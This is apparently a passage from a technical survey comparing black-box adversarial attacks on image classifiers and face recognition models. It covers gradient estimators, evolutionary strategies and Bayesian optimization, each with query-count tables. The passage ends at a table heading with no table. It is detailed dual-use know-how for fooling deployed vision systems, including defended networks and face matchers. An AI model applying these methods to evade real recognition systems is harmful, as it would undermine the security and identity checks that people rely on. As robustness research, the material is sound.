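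In the same experiments, the gains from tiles overlap with those from P-RGF, an optimizer that biases its random directions towards the gradient of a surrogate network, ResNet-152. Under ℓ2, tiles reduce P-RGF's adjusted mean by factors of 1.3 on Inception-v3, 1.4 on VGG-16 and 1.1 on ResNet-50, compared with 1.5, 2.1 and 1.6 for plain RGF. Cheng and colleagues call the surrogate gradient and tiles orthogonal sources of information because combining them works better than using either alone, but the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains.

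Tiles make RGF much more likely to succeed against defended networks. Under ℓ2, they raise its success rate from 41.5% to 70.4% against JPEG compression, from 19.5% to 54.9% against random changes to the input, and from 50.3% to 83.7% against a network trained to remove adversarial noise. This test did not include the bandit attack, so we don't know whether tiles would help it as much.

Guo and colleagues tested NES with and without a reduced search space, using cosine waves instead of tiles. They ran targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 and a budget of 100,000 queries, drawing the random vectors either from all pixels or from the lowest-frequency quarter of the waves. With the reduced space, the mean fell from 31,879 queries to 17,558, and the success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6%. The adjusted mean fell by a factor of 1.9. Keeping a quarter of the variables can increase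 the squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients at most fourfold, which would roughly halve the number of fixed-length steps. The measured saving is close to that limit, so the retained waves probably contain most of the useful part of the gradient.

### AutoZOOM's estimator and its decoders

AutoZOOM measures even less at each step. Until it first succeeds, it picks one random direction u of length 1 and uses two queries to compute:

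ĝ = b [f(x + βu) − f(x)] u / β.

The function f combines the attack loss with the squared length of the perturbation, β is a small distance, and b is a scaling factor. After the first success, the attack averages several directions per step to make the perturbation smaller. Tu and colleagues found little benefit from using more than four.

Their theory doesn't explain why one direction is enough. With the value of b they recommend, their bound on the expected squared error is about 4‖∇f‖², while an estimate of zero would have a squared error of only ‖∇f‖². The attack probably works because its update rule, ADAM, averages gradient estimates over many steps, much as the bandit attack does with v. ZOO also uses ADAM, so this averaging doesn't distinguish the two attacks.

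Tu and colleagues ran both estimators with both decoders (bilinear resizing and a trained autoencoder). All four combinations search the same number of variables on a given dataset. The table gives the mean number of queries to the first success in targeted attacks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

| Dataset | ZOO, bilinear | ZOO, learned | AutoZOOM, bilinear | AutoZOOM, learned |
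|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13,325 | 12,102 | 612 | 510 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,015 | 4,893 | 624 | 259 |
| ImageNet | 2,226,405 | 1,588,920 | 14,229 | 13,525 |

AutoZOOM's estimator reduces the mean query count by a factor of 16 to 24 on the two small datasets and by 117 to 156 on ImageNet. Almost all of the ImageNet reduction comes from using fewer queries per step. ZOO changes 128 variables at a time and uses 256 queries per step, while AutoZOOM uses 2. Dividing the bilinear mean query counts by these numbers gives about 8,700 steps for ZOO and 7,100 for AutoZOOM. The pattern is the same for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, where ZOO uses 271,628 queries, or about 1,060 steps, and AutoZOOM uses 1,695 queries, or about 850 steps.

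On the small datasets, AutoZOOM takes six to eight times as many steps as ZOO, which offsets part of the saving. Each ZOO step covers about two thirds of the 196 or 192 variables on these datasets, which gives a fairly complete gradient, but only 4% of the 3,072 variables on ImageNet. The advantage of a random direction over single-variable measurements therefore grows with the number of variables, even after a decoder has reduced that number.

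Replacing the bilinear decoder with the learned one has a much smaller effect. It cuts the mean by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2 on MNIST and 2.0 to 2.4 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the factor is 1.4 for ZOO but only 1.05 for AutoZOOM, and ZOO's success rate also rises from 76% to 92%. The CIFAR-10 gain may be partly due to the training data, because Tu and colleagues trained that autoencoder on 9,900 of the dataset's 10,000 test images and attacked images from the remaining 100. They recommend the bilinear version for practical tests because it needs no training.

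A separate ablation kept AutoZOOM's optimizer and removed the decoder. Compared with searching every pixel, the learned decoder reduced queries by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 1.7 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It reduced the number of variables by a factor of 4 on MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10, but the larger reduction brought little extra benefit.

On ImageNet, Tu and colleagues report a saving of at least 95% in queries. The attack over all pixels never succeeded, so the true saving is unknown. Counting each failure as the full budget of 200,000 queries would give 93%, which suggests that they used a different count.

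Despite this failure, a targeted attack on Inception-v3 can succeed in pixel space. NES searches the same pixels and succeeded on 99.2% of images in the label-access experiment described earlier, with a median of 11,550 queries. The two attacks measure perturbations differently, but the contrast suggests that AutoZOOM depends on its decoder because each of its steps uses so little information. In Cheng and colleagues' untargeted ℓ2 test on the same network, AutoZOOM had an adjusted mean of 3,546 queries, more than twice that of RGF over pixels. The 95% saving is therefore specific to AutoZOOM's optimizer, and a decoder would help a stronger optimizer less.

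### Fewer variables or smoother patterns

Tiles, bilinear grids and low-frequency waves all reduce the number of variables and also make the perturbation smoother. None of these query-limited ablations separates the two effects. The white-box comparison of frequency bands described earlier favours smoothness, and *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* adds that smoothing filters and bilinear resizing behaved much like a low-frequency restriction. But white-box attacks can't show the benefit of fewer variables.

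More recent attacks still tend to vary the size of the search space while keeping the same optimizer. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), a score-based attack that can target several top-ranked classes at once, draws its noise from 9,408 low-frequency waves. It tests other frequency cutoffs on 100 images, and the results support the cutoff that earlier attacks used.

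## Evolutionary attacks with the search space held fixed

An evolutionary attack keeps one or more candidate perturbations, changes them at random, and uses the resulting losses to decide which changes to keep. It doesn't need an explicit gradient estimate. Several papers run more than one evolutionary method over the same reduced grid, so we can see how much the optimizer matters when the search space is fixed.

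### GenAttack's genetic algorithm

GenAttack, the targeted attack that Alzantot and colleagues introduced, keeps a population of six perturbations, which start as uniform random noise within the ℓ∞ limit. The fitness F of a perturbation is the log-probability of the target class minus the log of the total probability of all the other classes. Each generation has four steps:

1. **Evaluation.** The attack queries each perturbation and stops if the fittest one produces the target label. Otherwise it copies the fittest into the next generation unchanged.
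2. **Selection.** For each of the other five places, it draws two parents, choosing each perturbation with probability proportional to exp(F/τ), where τ is a constant. With τ = 1, a perturbation with a fitness of −2 is about seven times as likely to become a parent as one with −4.
3. **Crossover.** It builds a child by taking each entry from one parent or the other at random.
4. **Mutation.** With probability ρ, it adds a random number between −αε and αε to an entry of the child. It then clips the child to the limit.

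Crossover should take more entries from the fitter parent, but the published formula gives the first parent a share of F₁/(F₁ + F₂), where F₁ and F₂ are the parents' fitnesses. Both fitnesses are usually negative before the attack succeeds, so the formula favours the worse parent. A parent with fitness −2 would contribute one third of the entries, and one with fitness −4 would contribute two thirds. The formula was probably meant to use the selection probabilities instead.

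On ImageNet, the attack also reduces its mutation settings when it stops making progress:

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ) and α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ),

where n increases by 1 whenever the best fitness fails to improve for 100 consecutive generations. Large mutations help the attack explore at first, and smaller ones let it refine a good perturbation later.

Fitness is measured for a whole perturbation, so a query doesn't show which entries were useful. This is a reason to expect the method to do better with fewer variables. Alzantot and colleagues tested it on 100 ImageNet images with random target classes, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 1,000,000 queries. The table gives success rates and the median number of queries per successful attack for Inception-v3 and an adversarially trained version of it.

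| Attack | Inception-v3 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm over pixels, fixed rates | 100%, 97,493 | 93%, 163,995 |
| GenAttack, bilinear grid and adaptive rates | 100%, 11,081 | 95%, 21,966 |

The median falls by factors of 8.8 and 7.5, but the two rows differ in both the search space and the mutation schedule. Alzantot and colleagues credit the grid with a significant improvement. They also found that the adaptive mutation rate beat every fixed rate they tried, so the grid probably doesn't account for the whole gain. They did not report results for the grid with fixed rates or for pixels with adaptive rates.

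The genetic algorithm is a weak optimizer over pixels. With fixed rates, it needed about eight times as many queries as NES, which had a median of 11,550 in the label-access experiment. That experiment differed mainly in its test images. Only the full GenAttack came close to NES.

### The (1+1) evolution strategy

The (1+1) evolution strategy, or (1+1)-ES, keeps one point z and a step size σ. At each step it draws a random vector u, queries z′ = z + σu, and compares the loss with the best so far:

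- If z′ is at least as good, it moves to z′ and doubles σ.
- If z′ is worse, it stays at z and divides σ by 2^(1/4), or about 1.19.

One success cancels the effect of four failures, so σ stays steady when one step in five succeeds (the "one-fifth rule"). The method stores only z and σ, and its computation per query grows in proportion to the number of variables.

The entries of u can come from a Gaussian or a Cauchy distribution. About 20% of Cauchy entries fall beyond ±3, compared with 0.27% of Gaussian entries, so a Cauchy step changes some variables a lot and most of them moderately.

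### Full and diagonal CMA-ES

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a population of candidates in each generation. Candidate i is z + σuᵢ, where uᵢ is a Gaussian vector with covariance matrix C. The attack ranks the candidates by loss, keeps the better half, and gives them weights wᵢ that sum to 1, with the largest for the best candidate. It then updates the centre:

z ← z + σ Σ wᵢuᵢ.

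It also keeps a path p, a running average of recent moves, and updates the matrix:

p ← (1 − a)p + √(a(2 − a)μₑ) Σ wᵢuᵢ,

C ← (1 − c₁ − c₂)C + c₁ppᵀ + c₂ Σ wᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ.

a, c₁ and c₂ are learning rates, and μₑ = 1/Σwᵢ² is the effective number of candidates in the average. If good moves tend to change two variables in the same direction, their entry in C becomes positive and later candidates tend to change them together. The method increases σ when successive moves point the same way and decreases it when they cancel out.

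Like the (1+1)-ES, CMA-ES uses only the order of the losses, so replacing the true class's probability with its logarithm would change neither, although it would affect NES and the selection step in GenAttack.

For m variables, the covariance matrix C has m(m + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is about 28 million for a 50 × 50 × 3 grid and 36 billion for all the pixel values of an Inception-v3 image. CMA-ES also needs a square root of C to draw candidates. Diagonal CMA-ES keeps only the m variances, so its memory and computation grow linearly with m, but it can't learn that two variables should change together.

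Full CMA-ES over pixels is practical for small images. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks*, ran it on MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels and need about 308,000 covariance matrix entries. They compared it with a genetic algorithm and two other evolutionary methods, letting every attack run until it succeeded, and CMA-ES did best on their measure, which was how close the images stayed to the originals.

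On larger grids, the number of queries limits what CMA-ES can learn. In the usual settings, as Qiao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSplat*, list them, c₁ and c₂ fall with the square of the number of variables:

c₁ ≈ 2/m² and c₂ ≈ 2(μₑ − 2 + 1/μₑ)/m².

With 3,072 variables and 25 candidates per generation, μₑ is about 7 and the two rates add up to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. After 400 generations, or 10,000 queries, the initial matrix still has 99.95% of the weight. Replacing most of it would take on the order of 19 million queries. Within the budgets in this section, full CMA-ES therefore behaves much like a method that samples from a Gaussian with a fixed, round shape, averages its better candidates and adjusts its step length. Its moves resemble NES steps that use ranks instead of differences in loss.

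### Five attacks on the same tiles

Meunier and colleagues conducted the broadest test of optimizers on a fixed grid. They ran the bandit attack, the Cauchy (1+1)-ES and three versions of CMA-ES on Inception-v3, with ε = 0.05 and 50 tiles per side. The budget was 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. The failure-adjusted means below come from their results.

| Attack | Untargeted success | Adjusted mean | Targeted success | Adjusted mean |
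|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 95.1% | 1,436 | 92.5% | 30,940 |
| Cauchy (1+1)-ES | 97.3% | 766 | 83.2% | 24,944 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 98.7% | 745 | 94.0% | 12,362 |
| Full CMA-ES | 99.2% | 705 | 100% | 6,662 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, vertices | 97.4% | 732 | 64.2% | 41,550 |

The choice of optimizer has much more effect on targeted attacks, the harder goal, than on untargeted ones. Success rates differ by 4.1 percentage points in untargeted attacks and by 35.8 points in targeted attacks. The adjusted means differ by a factor of 2.0 in untargeted attacks and 6.2 in targeted attacks. Among the three continuous evolution strategies, the ratio of the worst mean to the best rises from 1.1 to 3.7.

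Meunier and colleagues expected diagonal CMA-ES to suit targeted attacks because it can adapt a separate step size for each tile. Full CMA-ES did better, which they attribute to greater precision. Its success probably doesn't come from learning which tiles to change together, because the full covariance matrix can hardly change in so few queries. Averaging candidates and controlling the step length are more likely explanations. Running full CMA-ES with the covariance matrix fixed would test this.

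The small differences in the untargeted test are partly a result of selection, because the main comparison includes only the best-performing methods. An appendix gives results for some of the others on the same 50-tile grid:

| Optimizer | Untargeted success | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (1+1)-ES | 92.8% | 1,333 |
| Differential evolution | 76.0% | 2,931 |
| Random search | 38.2% | 6,381 |
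| Powell's method | 7.3% | 9,604 |

Differential evolution builds new candidates from the differences between old ones. Powell's method has the long initial sampling stage described earlier, so it uses most of its query budget before making much progress. Some optimizers still perform poorly with a good search space, even when the goal is easy.

The target network also affects the ranking. On VGG-16, where almost every untargeted attack succeeds, the simpler Cauchy strategy has an adjusted mean of 97 queries with 50 tiles, compared with 229 for full CMA-ES. The absolute difference is small, but the Cauchy strategy needs less than half as many queries. Using a population may waste queries when a few random tries are often enough.

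The optimizer matters most when a successful perturbation exists but is hard to find. Reducing ε makes an attack harder without separating the optimizers in the same way. At ε = 0.01, the adjusted means for untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 rise to between 3,504 and 3,993 for the four evolution strategies, so the highest is only 1.14 times the lowest. Each strategy fails on at least 19.6% of the images, and some of those images may have no successful perturbation on this grid.

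### Continuous values and vertices

The vertex version in the first of these tables uses the same tiles but a different search space. For the continuous methods, Meunier and colleagues compute each tile's change as:

D(z) = ε tanh(z).

The tanh keeps every change strictly between −ε and ε, as in TREMBA's decoder. The vertex version has two variables per tile, a and b, and sets the tile to +ε with probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ) and to −ε otherwise. This doubles the number of variables, and the same values of a and b can produce a different perturbation each time, and so a different loss.

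In untargeted attacks with diagonal CMA-ES, searching vertices instead of continuous values lowers the adjusted mean slightly, from 745 to 732. The median over successful attacks falls from 191 queries to 38, probably because every vertex query uses the whole perturbation limit. A continuous search that starts with standard Gaussian values uses, on average, only about 56% of the limit in its first query.

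In targeted attacks, the vertex version's adjusted mean is 3.4 times as high. Meunier and colleagues attribute its lower success rate in the untargeted test to the loss of intermediate values. But the random sampling may be a larger handicap than the restriction to vertices, because Parsimonious also searches only vertices and succeeded in 100% of the targeted attacks with a mean of 7,184 queries. This comparison is inconclusive because Parsimonious uses its own sequence of block sizes instead of the 50-tile grid.

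The continuous decoder also affects which optimizer does best. A tile comes close to the full change of ε only when z is large, reaching 99.5% of it at z = 3. Meunier and colleagues argue that this favours optimizers that take large steps or increase their step size quickly. Consistent with this, changing from Gaussian to Cauchy steps reduces the adjusted mean of the (1+1)-ES from 1,333 to 766. The medians over successes are almost equal, at 66 and 63 queries, so the gain comes mainly from the difficult images. Cauchy steps might help less with a decoder that reached ±ε at finite z.

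### An adversarially trained network

Tiles were less useful against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Meunier and colleagues attacked 1,000 images with ε = 8/256 and a budget of 20,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, a grid with 32 tiles per side is the full pixel space.

| Attack | 10 tiles | 20 tiles | 32 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 29.1% | 33.8% | 34.8% |
| Cauchy (1+1)-ES | 29.5% | 30.5% | 31.7% |
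| Diagonal CMA-ES | 30.5% | 31.3% | 34.7% |
| Full CMA-ES | 30.4% | 40.2% | 40.2% |

With the coarsest grid, every attack succeeded on about 30% of the images, and the three evolution strategies averaged 363 to 429 queries when they succeeded. Success rates above 35% required both a finer grid and full CMA-ES. Full CMA-ES had the same success rate over 20 tiles as over pixels, but its successful attacks averaged 1,676 queries with tiles and 2,311 with pixels.

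Parsimonious did slightly better than any of these attacks, with a success rate of 42% and a mean of 1,130 queries. The 1.8-percentage-point difference in success rate is within the sampling error for 1,000 images, but Parsimonious also had a lower mean than full CMA-ES on either of the finer grids. A white-box attack with 20 gradient steps succeeded on only 36% of images, so it probably didn't find all the successful perturbations within the limit.

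### A larger gap on a similar grid

In *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) found a much larger difference between optimizers in untargeted attacks. They ran a (1+1)-ES, NES and CMA-ES over a 32 × 32 × 3 grid, enlarged by nearest-neighbour upsampling, with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The table shows the success rates and failure-adjusted means they report.

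| Network | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.2%, 2,006 | 94.9%, 829 | 100%, 156 |
| Inception-v3 | 69.5%, 3,127 | 86.9%, 1,766 | 98.9%, 451 |
| ResNet-50 | 70.7%, 2,994 | 89.8%, 1,496 | 99.9%, 294 |

On Inception-v3, CMA-ES outperforms the (1+1)-ES by a factor of 6.9. In Meunier and colleagues' results for 30 tiles, with the same ε, budget and cross-entropy loss, the factor is 2.5 for the Gaussian (1+1)-ES and 1.3 for the Cauchy version. CMA-ES succeeds on 98.9% of images in both papers, so the papers differ mostly in their results for the (1+1)-ES.

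The decoder may explain part of it. Qiu and colleagues draw the starting values from a standard Gaussian and clip the perturbation to ±0.05. About 96% of the starting values lie outside that range, so the first query is close to random tiled noise with values mostly at ±0.05. If the program keeps the unclipped values, later steps much smaller than 1 change few pixels, and the one-fifth rule shrinks the steps after repeated failures, so the search would stall. This fits the results on ResNet-50, where the (1+1)-ES needed an average of only 88.5 queries when it succeeded but failed on 29.3% of images after 10,000 queries.

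NES is also at a disadvantage because Qiu and colleagues gave it a population of 1. The NES attacks described earlier averaged many random directions before each step. Qiu and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES may do better because it uses a population of 25, but say this needs further investigation. Running NES with the same population would be a simple test of this explanation.

In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, the (1+1)-ES succeeded on 6.2% of images, NES on 4.2% and CMA-ES on 77.1%. The gap in success rates was larger for this harder goal, as in Meunier and colleagues' experiment. In untargeted attacks on the same network, reducing ε from 0.09 to 0.01 widened the gap between CMA-ES and the (1+1)-ES from 5 percentage points to 61. But the ratio of their adjusted means fell from 8.3 to 2.5, because both methods failed more often and each failure counts as 10,000 queries.

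### Label-only attacks on face recognition

*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su et al., 2019) tested the parts of an evolutionary attack separately. Like the boundary attack, this attack uses only predicted labels and moves from a misclassified image towards the original, but it chooses its steps using a (1+1) version of CMA-ES with a diagonal covariance matrix.

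At each step, the attack draws Gaussian values on a 45 × 45 × 3 grid and keeps a twentieth of them, favouring the variables with the largest variances in C. It enlarges the result by bilinear interpolation and adds a small step towards the original image. If the new image still has the wrong label and is closer to the original, the attack moves to it and updates p and C.

The step towards the original is essential because random steps alone rarely succeed. For random Gaussian steps over all pixels with equal variances, Dong and colleagues show that the probability of an improvement is at most about 4r²/(σ²n²) when n is large, where r is the current distance from the original and n is the number of pixel values. Their images have 37,632 pixel values and they set σ to 0.01r, so fewer than one random step in 35,000 would succeed. The attack adjusts the size of the step towards the original to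 keep the success rate near one in five.

The table below gives the mean squared error between the adversarial and original images after 10,000 queries, in units of 10⁻⁵. The goal of each attack is to stop a face recognition model from matching two photographs of the same person. The test uses three models and 500 pairs of photographs. Each row below the boundary attack adds one part to the attack in the row above.

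| Attack | SphereFace | CosFace | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 70 | 77 | 150 |
| Evolutionary attack, equal variances, all pixels | 26 | 25 | 42 |
| With adapted variances | 24 | 23 | 38 |
| With selection of variables | 17 | 16 | 26 |
| With the 45 × 45 × 3 grid | 3.4 | 3.3 | 5.2 |

On SphereFace, the full attack reduces the error to about a twentieth of the boundary attack's. The basic evolutionary search accounts for a factor of 2.7, adapting the variances for 1.1, selecting variables for 1.4 and the grid for 5.0. In attacks that impersonate another person, the grid's factor is between 4.3 and 4.5 on the three models. These factors depend on the order in which we add the parts, and Dong and colleagues did not test the grid without the other parts.

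Adapting the variances has little effect, even though the matrix C has time to change. Dong and colleagues update C after each successful step with a fixed learning rate of 0.001, so after 2,000 successes in 10,000 queries, the initial variances would have only about 14% of their original weight. The variances are somewhat more useful for deciding which variables to change. On SphereFace, choosing variables with equal probability reduces the error from 24 to 20, and favouring those with large variances reduces it to 17.

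A grid can also be too coarse for this attack. Dong and colleagues tried grid widths of 15, 30, 45, 60 and 112, where 112 is the full pixel space. The attack progressed faster on smaller grids, but the 15 × 15 × 3 grid left relatively large perturbations.

The advantage over the boundary attack also depends on the query budget. On SphereFace it falls from a factor of 20 after 10,000 queries to 1.5 after 100,000. In untargeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images with Inception-v3, it falls from 42 to about 4.

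### CMA-ES over low-frequency blocks

AdvSplat attacks neural networks that reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from a few photographs. It aims to make the reconstruction worse rather than change a label. Qiao and colleagues divide each photograph into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and change only the 3 × 3 lowest-frequency DCT coefficients in each block, which leaves 14% of the variables. They use either NES or diagonal CMA-ES, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

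The experiments cover both optimizers with and without the DCT, so the comparison is crossed. Averaged over three reconstruction networks and two datasets, the DCT gives either optimizer a higher final loss for the same number of samples. The results appear only as curves, so we can't calculate the interaction between the optimizer and the DCT. The pixel space contains every perturbation that the DCT version can produce, so the lower loss over pixels suggests that the pixel searches had not found the best perturbations available.

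Neither NES nor CMA-ES is better on every network. LPIPS measures reconstruction error as the perceptual distance between the rendered and true images. On one dataset, NES raises it from 0.228 to 0.581 for the network DepthSplat, while CMA-ES raises it to 0.514. For NoPoSplat, NES raises it from 0.165 to 0.417 and CMA-ES to 0.549. Qiao and colleagues suggest that NoPoSplat's gradients are harder to estimate, but they don't test this.

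The two optimizers also differ in their search spaces and query counts. The NES version estimates the gradient from low-frequency coefficients but then takes the sign of each pixel's value, which reintroduces high frequencies. CMA-ES keeps its perturbation within the low-frequency space until the final clipping. With the listed settings, NES uses 80 queries per iteration and CMA-ES uses 40, so 10,000 iterations take 800,000 and 400,000 queries respectively.

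The CMA-ES version probably adapts its variances very little, because it uses the learning rates for a full covariance matrix. A diagonal matrix has few enough entries to be learned much faster. For a single image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 21,168 variables in this space, the initial variances would keep more than 99.9% of their weight after 10,000 iterations.

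## Bayesian-optimization attacks and their dependence on few dimensions

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model of the loss to all the queries so far and uses the model to choose the next one. It suits attacks with a limited number of queries, but it works best with few variables, and a photograph has many pixels. Most of these attacks therefore search over a small grid of values instead of the full image.

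### Modelling the loss with a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process gives every point z a predicted loss and an uncertainty, on the assumption that nearby points have similar losses. A kernel k(z, z′) sets how similar they should be. The attacks in this section mostly use the Matérn-5/2 kernel:

k(z, z′) = (1 + √5 r + 5r²/3) exp(−√5 r),

where r is the distance between the two points divided by a length scale, which the attack fits to its data. The kernel is 1 when the points coincide, 0.52 at one length scale and 0.03 at three.

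After T queries, let y be the list of observed losses, rescaled to average zero. Let k(z) be the list of kernel values between z and each queried point, and K the T × T matrix of kernel values between the queried points. The posterior mean and variance, as Ru, Cobb and colleagues (2020), in *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack*, give them, are:

μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(z).

The prediction is a weighted sum of the past losses, and the uncertainty σ is small near points that the attack has already queried.

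An acquisition function turns these two numbers into a score, and the attack queries the point with the highest score. Expected improvement is the average amount by which the loss at z should exceed the best loss so far, L*:

EI(z) = (μ − L*)Φ(γ) + σφ(γ), with γ = (μ − L*)/σ,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard normal variable. Suppose the only query so far had a rescaled loss of 1:

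| Distance from the query, in length scales | Predicted loss | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.148 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.088 |

The best next query lies at a moderate distance, where the predicted loss is still high but the outcome is uncertain. Ru and colleagues use another common score, the upper confidence bound μ + 2σ.

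The search for the highest score uses only the model, so it takes computing time but no queries. Fitting the model takes time proportional to T³, because the attack has to factorize K. A fit to 10,000 queries therefore takes about 1,000 times as long as a fit to 1,000, and the attack refits repeatedly. Ru and colleagues recommend their method only where queries cost much more than computation.

### Why many variables weaken the model

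The number of variables, m, hardly affects how long K takes to compute, but it does affect how informative the distances between points are. The squared distance between two random points in a box is a sum of m independent terms, so the standard deviation of the distance is about 0.59/√m of its average. That is 8% for 49 variables, 2.4% for 588 and 0.15% for the 150,528 pixel values of a 224 × 224 image.

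When all the distances are nearly equal, the kernel has nearly the same value c for every pair of points. The posterior mean at a new random point is then about c Σy / (1 − c + cT), which is zero because the rescaled losses average zero. The model predicts the same loss for every such point, so it can't rank them.

The acquisition function can still choose points close to the best queries, where the model is more useful. But with a single length scale, the slope of μ at any point is a weighted sum of the directions to the queried points, so T queries provide information about at most T directions, the same limit that gradient estimators have. A thousand queries could cover all the directions of a 588-variable grid, but only 0.7% of the directions in pixel space.

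Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, call a search over the 268,203 values of an Inception-v3 image practically infeasible. Later experiments suggest that this is too strong. Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, ran Bayesian optimization and RGF, the memoryless gradient estimator described earlier, with and without a reduced space. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 1,000 queries. Their results give these failure-adjusted means:

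| Network | Bayesian, pixels | Bayesian, reduced | Gain | RGF, pixels | RGF, reduced | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 259 | 157 | 1.6× | 597 | 415 | 1.4× |
| MobileNet-v2 | 152 | 118 | 1.3× | 482 | 428 | 1.1× |
| ViT-B/16 | 395 | 280 | 1.4× | 677 | 571 | 1.2× |

Bayesian optimization succeeded on 89.2% of the images on Inception-v3 when it searched over all the pixels, compared with 94.1% in the reduced space. On every network, it needed fewer queries over all the pixels than RGF did in the reduced space. Reducing the space therefore helps Bayesian optimization but isn't necessary to run it.

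The reduced space appears to help Bayesian optimization slightly more than RGF, but this comparison understates RGF's gain because RGF over pixels failed within the query budget on 35% to 56% of the images. A reduced space can also save queries on vision transformers, as the ViT-B/16 row shows.

The same paper also changes the prior mean, the value μ returns to far from any queried point. This is normally zero, but Cheng, Miao and colleagues set it to λ times the loss of a surrogate network, ResNet-152, and fit λ to the queries. On Inception-v3, this lowers the adjusted mean from 259 to 191 over pixels and from 157 to 132 in the reduced space, so the gains from the surrogate and from the smaller space partly overlap. Fixing λ at 1 raises the mean over pixels to 505, because a surrogate that doesn't match the target steers the search in the wrong direction.

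### BayesOpt attack and its additive model

Ru and colleagues introduced an attack that works on a small grid with bilinear interpolation and tries to make the classifier output a chosen class. Even a 14 × 14 × 3 grid has 588 variables, and a Gaussian process usually handles about 20 or fewer, so they tested two changes to the plain method.

The first change is an additive model. It assumes that the loss is a sum of separate functions, each depending on its own group of variables:

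L(z) = L₁(z in group 1) + L₂(z in group 2) + … + L_M(z in group M).

With M = 12 groups, a 588-variable grid has 49 variables per group. The kernel compares points within each group, where distances vary more, and the attack can maximize the acquisition function one group at a time. Every 40 queries, the attack draws 20 random groupings of the variables and keeps the one that best fits the data. In a test on 20 CIFAR-10 images, this method succeeded in 94% of attacks, compared with 87% for grouping variables by how much their values had recently changed. No test used a single random grouping, so we don't know how much choosing among 20 helps.

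The second change lets the attack choose its own grid size. Without making extra queries, it converts past queries to several grids, fits a model on each and picks the grid whose model makes the observed losses most probable. In an earlier trial of seven fixed grids on five CIFAR-10 images, the best size varied from image to image.

Ru and colleagues compared these attacks with AutoZOOM and GenAttack, the genetic algorithm described earlier. They ran 450 targeted attacks on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1,000 queries per attack, and 50 attacks on ImageNet, with a budget of 2,000. The table gives success rates and failure-adjusted means.

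| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 97%, 122 | 87%, 323 | 60%, 1,524 |
| Plain model, learned grid size | 98%, 139 | 87%, 334 | 32%, 1,660 |
| Plain model, fixed grid | 82%, 243 | 72%, 417 | 16%, 1,877 |
| GenAttack | 92%, 280 | 68%, 544 | 12%, 1,912 |
| AutoZOOM | 99%, 272 | 38%, 679 | 2%, 1,989 |

The comparison with GenAttack is fairer because, on ImageNet, GenAttack used the same interpolation as the Bayesian attacks (from 48 × 48 × 3 to 96 × 96 × 3 and then to full size), with the same ℓ∞ limit and budget. The plain Gaussian process succeeded on 8 of the 50 images and GenAttack on 6, a difference too small to mean much. The additive model succeeded on 30. The optimizer therefore made a large difference when the grid was fixed, but most of that difference came from the additive assumption rather than from Bayesian optimization in general.

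AutoZOOM had the same budget but a different success test. It isn't designed to stay within an ℓ∞ limit, so Ru and colleagues checked afterwards whether it had. They note that their check let some pixels exceed the limit, which would help AutoZOOM. On ImageNet, AutoZOOM also used its own recommended grid. Its 2% success rate is therefore weak evidence about its optimizer.

An appendix runs four optimizers on the same grids. These are the failure-adjusted means for targeted attacks on seven MNIST digits, assuming the main experiment's budget of 1,000 queries:

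| Optimizer | 14 × 14 | 16 × 16 | 28 × 28 (all pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 86 | 72 | 100 |
| Plain model | 189 | 108 | 241 |
| GenAttack | 262 | 260 | 501 |
| AutoZOOM | 270 | 309 | 259 |

Going from all the pixels to the 16 × 16 grid reduces the mean by a factor of 2.2 for the plain model and 1.9 for GenAttack, but only 1.4 for the additive model. AutoZOOM gets slightly worse. The additive model thus depends less on a small grid, as expected if its groups already reduce the problem with distances. These results cover only seven digits, and the full MNIST image has only 784 pixels, so the pattern may not hold for photographs.

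A similar test on 27 CIFAR-10 images shows that a grid can also be too small. The additive model's adjusted mean is 426 queries on an 8 × 8 × 3 grid, 292 on 14 × 14 × 3 and 329 on 16 × 16 × 3.

### Bayes-Attack with 200 queries

Shukla, Willmott and colleagues introduced Bayes-Attack, an untargeted attack. It searches a grid of at most 972 variables and chooses queries by expected improvement. It enlarges the grid by nearest-neighbour upsampling, so its perturbations are made up of tiles. Using one pattern for all three colour channels requires fewer variables, but separate patterns worked much better on ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

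The main experiment uses 10,000 ImageNet images, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 200 queries. The table gives success rates and failure-adjusted means.

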